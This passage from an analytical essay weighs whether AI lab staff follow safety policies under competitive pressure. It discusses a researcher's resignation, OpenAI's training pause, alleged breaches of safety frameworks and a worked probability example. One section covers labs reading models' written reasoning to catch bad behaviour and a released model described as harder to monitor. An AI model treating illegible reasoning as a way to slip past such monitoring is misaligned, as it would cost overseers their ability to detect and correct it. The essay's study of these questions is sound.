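David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he argued that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough". He was complaining about culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he wanted the kind of rigour found at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

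Robinson also criticised the company's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its protections. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which he expects to grow as models become more capable. If he is right, serious failures would still happen even if OpenAI's staff followed every rule, because the company's approach depends on learning from those failures.

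Of the four views, Robinson's criticism mostly supports the one about leaders and competition, because leaders choose the launch schedule. It also fits the research on hospital staff and Boeing's engineers, who faced pressure from workload and deadlines. Robinson was well placed to see whether the schedule left enough time for testing, because he had to write up the results. But he is one person explaining why he resigned, and someone who found the pace reasonable would have had little reason to write an essay about it.

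His essay appeared two days after the dismissals, but no one has reported a connection between them. He had already decided to leave, so his willingness to speak is weak evidence about whether his former colleagues felt able to.

### What staff and leaders did under competition

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, kept its largest training run on hold for longer, and moved staff to work on security and alignment. It described the cost and the delays to its research as significant. The pause contradicts the strictest version of the competition view, which predicts that no lab will slow down while its rivals continue. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by then, so although the pause shows that a lab can stop during a race after a scandal, it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have stopped without one. In early July, when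 it had found a serious breach that the public didn't know about, it resumed testing within two days.

Employees also seem to have changed some of their leaders' decisions. Researchers and other staff told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to take safety and regulation seriously to keep their best researchers. OpenAI's spokesperson said instead that the company's positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to a political backlash, so it is hard to tell how much the staff achieved. Still, these examples count against the idea that staff motives hardly matter once leaders are competing.

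A dispute over monitoring shows how staff might affect the race more directly. Labs rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and some new techniques may make models more capable but their reasoning harder to read. A lab that refuses such a technique could fall behind one that uses it. Before his dismissal, Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, and he says board members and senior executives knew this. In the race model, the remedy is an agreement of this kind, and a researcher trusted by people at several labs may be better able to arrange one than a chief executive competing with them. Arranging one also requires many conversations with outsiders, and Balesni says the company held such conversations against him.

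OpenAI's leaders say they want the same thing. But in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two other critics of the labs (2026) point out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race into models that can't be monitored. OpenAI itself says Astra is harder to monitor. The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, since OpenAI must have designed Astra long before the chief scientist's statement. But the release does fit the prediction that leaders will relax a standard they believe in when keeping it would be expensive.

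### Admitted and alleged breaches

Companies rarely announce that they have broken their own safety policies. Anthropic did so in its 2024 review, when it reported late and weak evaluations.

Outsiders have made most of the other accusations. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's compliance with its Preparedness Framework "inconsistent" and notes claims that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety law. The group also complains that the framework was 17 months old by September 2026, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework without changing it, so this isn't necessarily a breach.

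All of these cases concern what a company did, and they reveal almost nothing about whether individual employees ignored an instruction, misunderstood it or followed it exactly. The Gemini information, for example, could have been late because someone was careless, because a manager set an impossible schedule or because Google's leaders thought the pledge allowed it.

None of them involved a lab punishing someone for skipping a test or doing it badly. The best-known dismissals of safety researchers, Aschenbrenner's in 2024 and the three in 2026, were over the handling of information. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI organised its plan around security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, not staff discipline. Leaving discipline out may well have been right, because punishing the responders who gave the wrong advice in June could have taught others to say less about what they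 had seen.

Labs may discipline people without publicising it, for good reasons such as the employee's privacy, and those penalties can still deter colleagues. But staff who can name four people dismissed over their handling of information, and nobody dismissed over a weak evaluation, may reasonably conclude that their employer enforces secrecy more strictly than testing.

### What public cases leave out

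Safety policies mostly require routine work, such as rerunning an evaluation, recording a change or refusing a colleague access to a model's weights. Newspapers don't report that an engineer did this work properly, and few people hear about it when she doesn't, unless something goes wrong. The public record is therefore a poor guide to whether staff usually comply.

A year without a public case is weak evidence that a lab's staff follow its testing policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose two labs each require 500 tests a year. Staff skip 10 of them at the careful lab and 80 at the careless one, and each skipped test has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming public. The careful lab then has about a 95% chance of a year with no public case, and the careless lab about 67%. If a lab is initially judged equally likely to be careful or careless, a year with no public case raises the chance that it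 is careful from 50% to only about 59%.

A public case would normally be stronger evidence, because the careless lab is much more likely to have one. But this depends on how cases become public. If the careful lab publishes every test it misses, it will have ten public cases in a year, while the careless lab will probably have none.
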